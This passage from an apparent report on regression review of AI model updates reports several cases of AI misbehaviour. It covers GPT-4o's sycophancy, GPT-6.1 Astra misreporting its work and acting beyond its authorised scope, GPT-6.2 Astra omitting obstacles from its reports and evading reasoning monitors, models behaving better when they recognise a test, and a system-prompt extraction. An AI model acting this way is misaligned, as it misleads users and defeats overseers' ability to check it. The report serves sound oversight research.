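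Sometimes the company can't go back to the previous version, for example because the supplier has retired the old model or changed it without notice. Going back can also be unsafe, because the old version may have a security hole or may still label a swollen leg after surgery as routine when a new guideline makes it urgent. The company would then have to choose between two unsafe versions.

As a fallback that doesn't depend on the supplier, the hospital can switch off the labels and have staff read messages in order of arrival. Urgent messages would then wait behind routine ones, so the hospital would need more people reading. It should rehearse this in advance.

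## Whether reviewing each update catches regressions

Plans, paired tests and staged releases take time and money. Before a regulator requires them, it would help to know how many bad updates they stop and how many good ones they delay.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could collect updates, some with known regressions and some without, and give them to reviewers without telling them which are which. They would then count the regressions the reviewers caught, the regressions they missed, and the harmless updates they blocked.

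| Out of 100 updates (invented figures) | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a serious regression | 14 | 6 |
| 80 without one | 8 | 72 |

In this example, review lowers the share of bad updates among those released from 20% to about 8% (6 of 78). But the company also delays eight good updates, some of which may have fixed errors that were harming patients.

As bad updates become rarer, reviewers block more good updates for each bad one they catch. If only 5 updates in 100 were bad, equally skilled reviewers would catch three or four of them and block nine or ten good ones.

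Known regressions are hard to get. Researchers could plant them, for example by fine-tuning the message assistant on data with most of the urgent messages removed, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Real regressions would be more convincing, but researchers only know about the ones somebody has noticed, so the study would leave out those that are hardest to detect. The experiment would also need about 80 updates with regressions to estimate a 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

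Some research on testing comes close to showing whether review catches regressions. Zhang and colleagues counted wrong releases in their simulations, but their simulated reviewer always measures whatever got worse, and a real reviewer may not. Chishti and colleagues tested their release gate without a list of known regressions to check its decisions against.

Recall records and companies' accounts of single updates are weaker evidence. Recall records include faults that got through, but not updates that a reviewer stopped. Companies also have more reason to explain an update in detail when it has failed in public.

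### Recalls after software changes

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports the agency's analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a software change made after the device's first production and distribution. Such changes therefore caused about 6% of all the recalls.

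The FDA uses these figures to argue for software validation, which it calls a principal means of avoiding such defects. The figures show that a device can pass its first checks and become defective through a later change, but it's much harder to tell from them whether checking each change works.

The FDA does not say how many changes the makers made, so the recall counts don't show how likely a single change was to cause a recall. A product has one first release but may have dozens of updates. Changes led to almost four times as many recalls as the original software, but if each product had 20 changes, a single change was only about a fifth as likely to cause a recall as the first release was.

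Most of the recalls also probably predate the regulation that requires makers to validate their software, which took effect in June 1997. Some makers may have tested their changes thoroughly and others hardly at all, so the 79% is not the failure rate of any particular kind of review.

Generative products would also be recalled less often for the same amount of harm. An ordinary programming error tends to give the same wrong result each time, so an engineer can reproduce it and trace it to a change. The message assistant's extra misses would look like the ones the incumbent already makes, so the company might never notice them or issue a recall.

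*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. An early recall could mean that the approved version was faulty from the start or that the first update broke it, and a recorded cause of "measurement error" is consistent with both.

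The right remedy depends on whether faults were present at approval or introduced by later updates. If most were present at approval, regulators should ask for more evidence before the first sale, and reviewing updates would do little about them. To show that an update introduced a fault, a recall record would have to name the version in which the fault first appeared and confirm that the previous version worked.

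The same gap makes it hard to judge change control plans by their results. Comparing recalls of devices with and without a plan could mislead, because makers who ask for a plan presumably expect to update often, and more updates mean more chances for a recall. A fair comparison needs the number of updates, which makers do not have to report. If they sent the FDA a short summary with each release, as suggested earlier, the agency could start to work out what the plans achieve.

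### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a review that failed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

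The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The FDA asks makers about the combined effect of planned changes because it wants them to look for this sort of interaction.

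Before release, the company had run its stored tests of ability, chat and personality on the update, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It had also run an *A/B test*, giving a small number of users the new version while the others kept the old one, and those who got the update seemed to like it.

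Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI now says it made "the wrong call" when it followed its quantitative results instead of these impressions.

The fault was foreseeable. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the requirement had no acceptance criterion that an update could fail.

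A subtler flaw in the A/B test was that it measured users' approval, which training had just rewarded the model for winning. A model that has learned to flatter should do well in such a test because it flatters. Testing ten times as many users would have measured approval more precisely but would not have fixed this flaw. The message company could easily repeat the mistake by training the assistant on the replies clinicians sent and then judging it by how much of each draft they keep. A tired clinician may keep a draft because it sounds agreeable.

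Monitoring worked better than review, at least in speed. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday it could tell from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so people had a great many conversations with the updated version in those few days.

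Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. These differences are hard to use as evidence that the old prompt caused the flattery. OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to suppress the flattery, so the two versions would differ whether or not the old one had caused it.

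It is unclear whether to count this case as a success or a failure of review. The formal tests missed the regression, some testers partly noticed it, and the people in charge overruled them. OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative warnings block a release even when the test results are good. That seems right given this episode, but its value depends on how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, which the company does not report. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, so even a complete record would be short.

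OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, to announce subtle updates as well as big ones, and to treat deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Until then it had mostly used its tests of hallucination and deception to track general progress.

### Three faults in Anthropic's service

Reviewing an update can only help if someone knows about it. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The cause was three faults in the systems that run the models, which Anthropic had not retrained. Two of the faults, misrouted requests and stray characters, are discussed earlier in this report. In the third, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the software chose poorer responses more often than it should have.

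This third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler mishandled the step that picks the most probable next tokens.

Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two bugs. The first degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, and got worse from August 29. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic added in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second bug had also affected an older model, Opus 3. The company declared the incident over on September 17.

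Customers got the repairs at different times. According to FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, Anthropic corrected the routing of requests on September 4, but the correction was not complete on Google's cloud service until September 16 and on Amazon's until September 18. Two hospitals using the same Claude model through different suppliers could therefore have had products that behaved differently for two weeks. A monitoring plan should test the model through the same route the product uses.

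A review before release would have missed all of this, because there was no release candidate to review. Anthropic's own monitoring also missed the problems for too long, as the company admitted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they at first looked like normal variation in performance.

Suppose, for example, that a fault affects 2% of the message assistant's requests and changes the label on a quarter of those, or 0.5% of all labels. Suppose also, as before, that 1% of labels change from night to night anyway. When the company reruns its 300 stored messages, it should expect four or five changed labels instead of three, which wouldn't set off any sensible alarm. A test that uses only the latest night's results could run for a year without detecting the fault. The company would have to pool about 2,800 reruns, more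 than nine nights' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By then the fault would have changed the labels on over 120 patients' messages.

Some customers suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality to save money. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the bugs alone were responsible. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but customers who saw only the outputs could not have distinguished a bug from a cheaper setting. The contract terms suggested earlier would require the supplier to report either one.

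### A model that failed its tests

The clearest example of a review that worked is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on September 28. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor.

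The OpenAI model had problems with honesty and with what the company calls "scope authorization". It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

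The pattern resembles that of the message assistant's first candidate, which labelled more messages correctly but missed more emergencies. OpenAI compared the new version with the old one on behaviour it wanted to protect, and did not let gains offset losses. Seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, poor results on deception tests stopped a major release.

This case does not prove that such reviews are reliable. Nobody outside the company has used the model widely, so there is no record of harm, or of its absence, to check the verdict against. The tests might have been too strict, though that seems unlikely because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to find the model acceptable. In the experiment described earlier, by contrast, somebody would know the right answer. Zeff also says it is rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety.

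In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but thinks a private company should not judge whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o episode partly supports him, because OpenAI released that model despite a warning. An outside reviewer might have given the testers' unease more weight. However, a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's test results in April 2025 would have seen good results. An independent reviewer can correct a bad decision, but can't make up for a missing test without the ability to run tests too.

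OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and described its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that document. During testing, OpenAI found that the model had become easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. The company adjusted the refusals, which Mowshowitz says partly solved the problem. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

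That last regression sounds related to the dishonesty that stopped GPT-6.1, yet this model was released. Both decisions could be right if the second regression was much smaller. An outsider would need both models' scores and the acceptance criteria, fixed before testing, to judge that. Finding a regression doesn't always lead to blocking the update, so a study of reviews should count the two separately.

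OpenAI appears to test routine updates more broadly now than it did in 2025. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety report for an October update to two smaller models, lists tests for jailbreaks, health questions, invented facts, obedience to restrictions, deception of users, and performance in cases that users had flagged. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also describes rerunning jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This is effectively a frozen regression suite, which protects well against old failures coming back, but someone still has to think of a new kind of failure before OpenAI can test for it.

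### False alarms and the ChatGPT study of 2023

A review can also report a regression that isn't there or misdescribe one that is. This happened in the best-known early attempt to track a commercial language model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose results on code came up earlier. In the first edition, they asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, which looked like a collapse in accuracy.

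The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. After testing numbers that were not prime, they concluded that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the update had changed the model's usual answer rather than reduced its ability to identify primes. A test of the message assistant that contained only urgent messages would have the same flaw, because a version that labelled everything urgent would score 100%.

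Chen's team later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. They attributed part of the drop to the newer version being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. The criticism was right about the dramatic first figures, but the newer version still gave worse results to people who used that prompt.

The distinction between behaviour and ability matters more to a researcher than to a hospital. For the hospital, the prompt is part of the product, so a wrong label is wrong even if better instructions would have corrected it. The distinction matters to the company because rewriting the prompt may restore a lost behaviour, while restoring a lost ability probably requires more training or a different model.

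### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's tests also found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

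A model that suspects a test does not necessarily act differently. If it does, comparisons between versions can go badly wrong. Suppose two versions both ignore a restriction in 10% of cases when they think the task is real, and in 1% when they think it is a test. The incumbent recognises half of the tests and the candidate recognises 96%:

*incumbent: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 1% = 5.5%*

*candidate: 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 1.4%*

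The candidate appears to break the restriction only a quarter as often as the existing version. If neither version mistakes ordinary use for a test, both will break it 10% of the time, and the update will have improved only the model's ability to recognise tests. More test cases would not reveal this, and neither would a non-inferiority margin, which the candidate easily meets.

The 96% is less informative unless reviewers also know how often the model identifies real work as a possible test. If it does so nearly all the time, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Reviewers should therefore measure this rate on live traffic as well.

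They could also score separately the cases in which the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, shows no suspicion of being tested. But this evidence may be becoming less reliable as well. Mowshowitz reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He also thinks GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without saying so, and concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume later versions will always recognise them. The evidence doesn't show that they always will, but he is right that equal scores from two successive versions are no longer good evidence of equal behaviour.

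A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure, because a model that misbehaves when it may be under observation is unlikely to behave better in private. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, did badly on tests of deception whether or not it recognised them. Reviewers can therefore still stop some bad updates, but they need more than a good score to approve one.

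How much this affects the message assistant depends on the test. Stored patient messages, sent through the usual software with the usual prompt, look the same to the model as live ones, so they give it little sign that it is being tested. Shadow running removes even that. The refusal tests are easier to recognise, because a list of 770 dangerous requests doesn't look like a hospital's inbox. The company could rewrite those requests in the style of real patients, mix them with ordinary messages, and check whether the refusal rate changes.

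### Which checks found which failures

These cases suggest that the choice of what to measure has mattered more than the amount of testing, and that faults that arise outside a planned release need a separate kind of check. The cases can't be used to calculate what share of regressions review catches.

| Type of failure | Case | What caught it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect added by a later software change | 192 US device recalls, 1992–1998 | Problems found after distribution, which led to recalls | Whatever checks the makers ran before release |
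| Unwanted behaviour with no test of its own | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some expert testers in part; user feedback within days | Stored tests and the A/B test |
| Fault in the service, with the same weights | Claude, August–September 2025 | Users' complaints and the investigation that followed | Anthropic's internal monitoring, for weeks; no release review applied |
| Loss of a protected behaviour in a more capable model | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests compared with the predecessor | Nothing known |
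| Weaker resistance to jailbreaks | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Tests before release, followed by a partial fix | Nothing known |
| Changed habit that looks like lost ability | GPT-4, March–June 2023 | A test with both kinds of number | The original test, which contained only primes |
| Better behaviour in tests than in use | Possible in any model that recognises tests | Comparison with live or shadow traffic, if anyone makes it | A good score on an artificial test |
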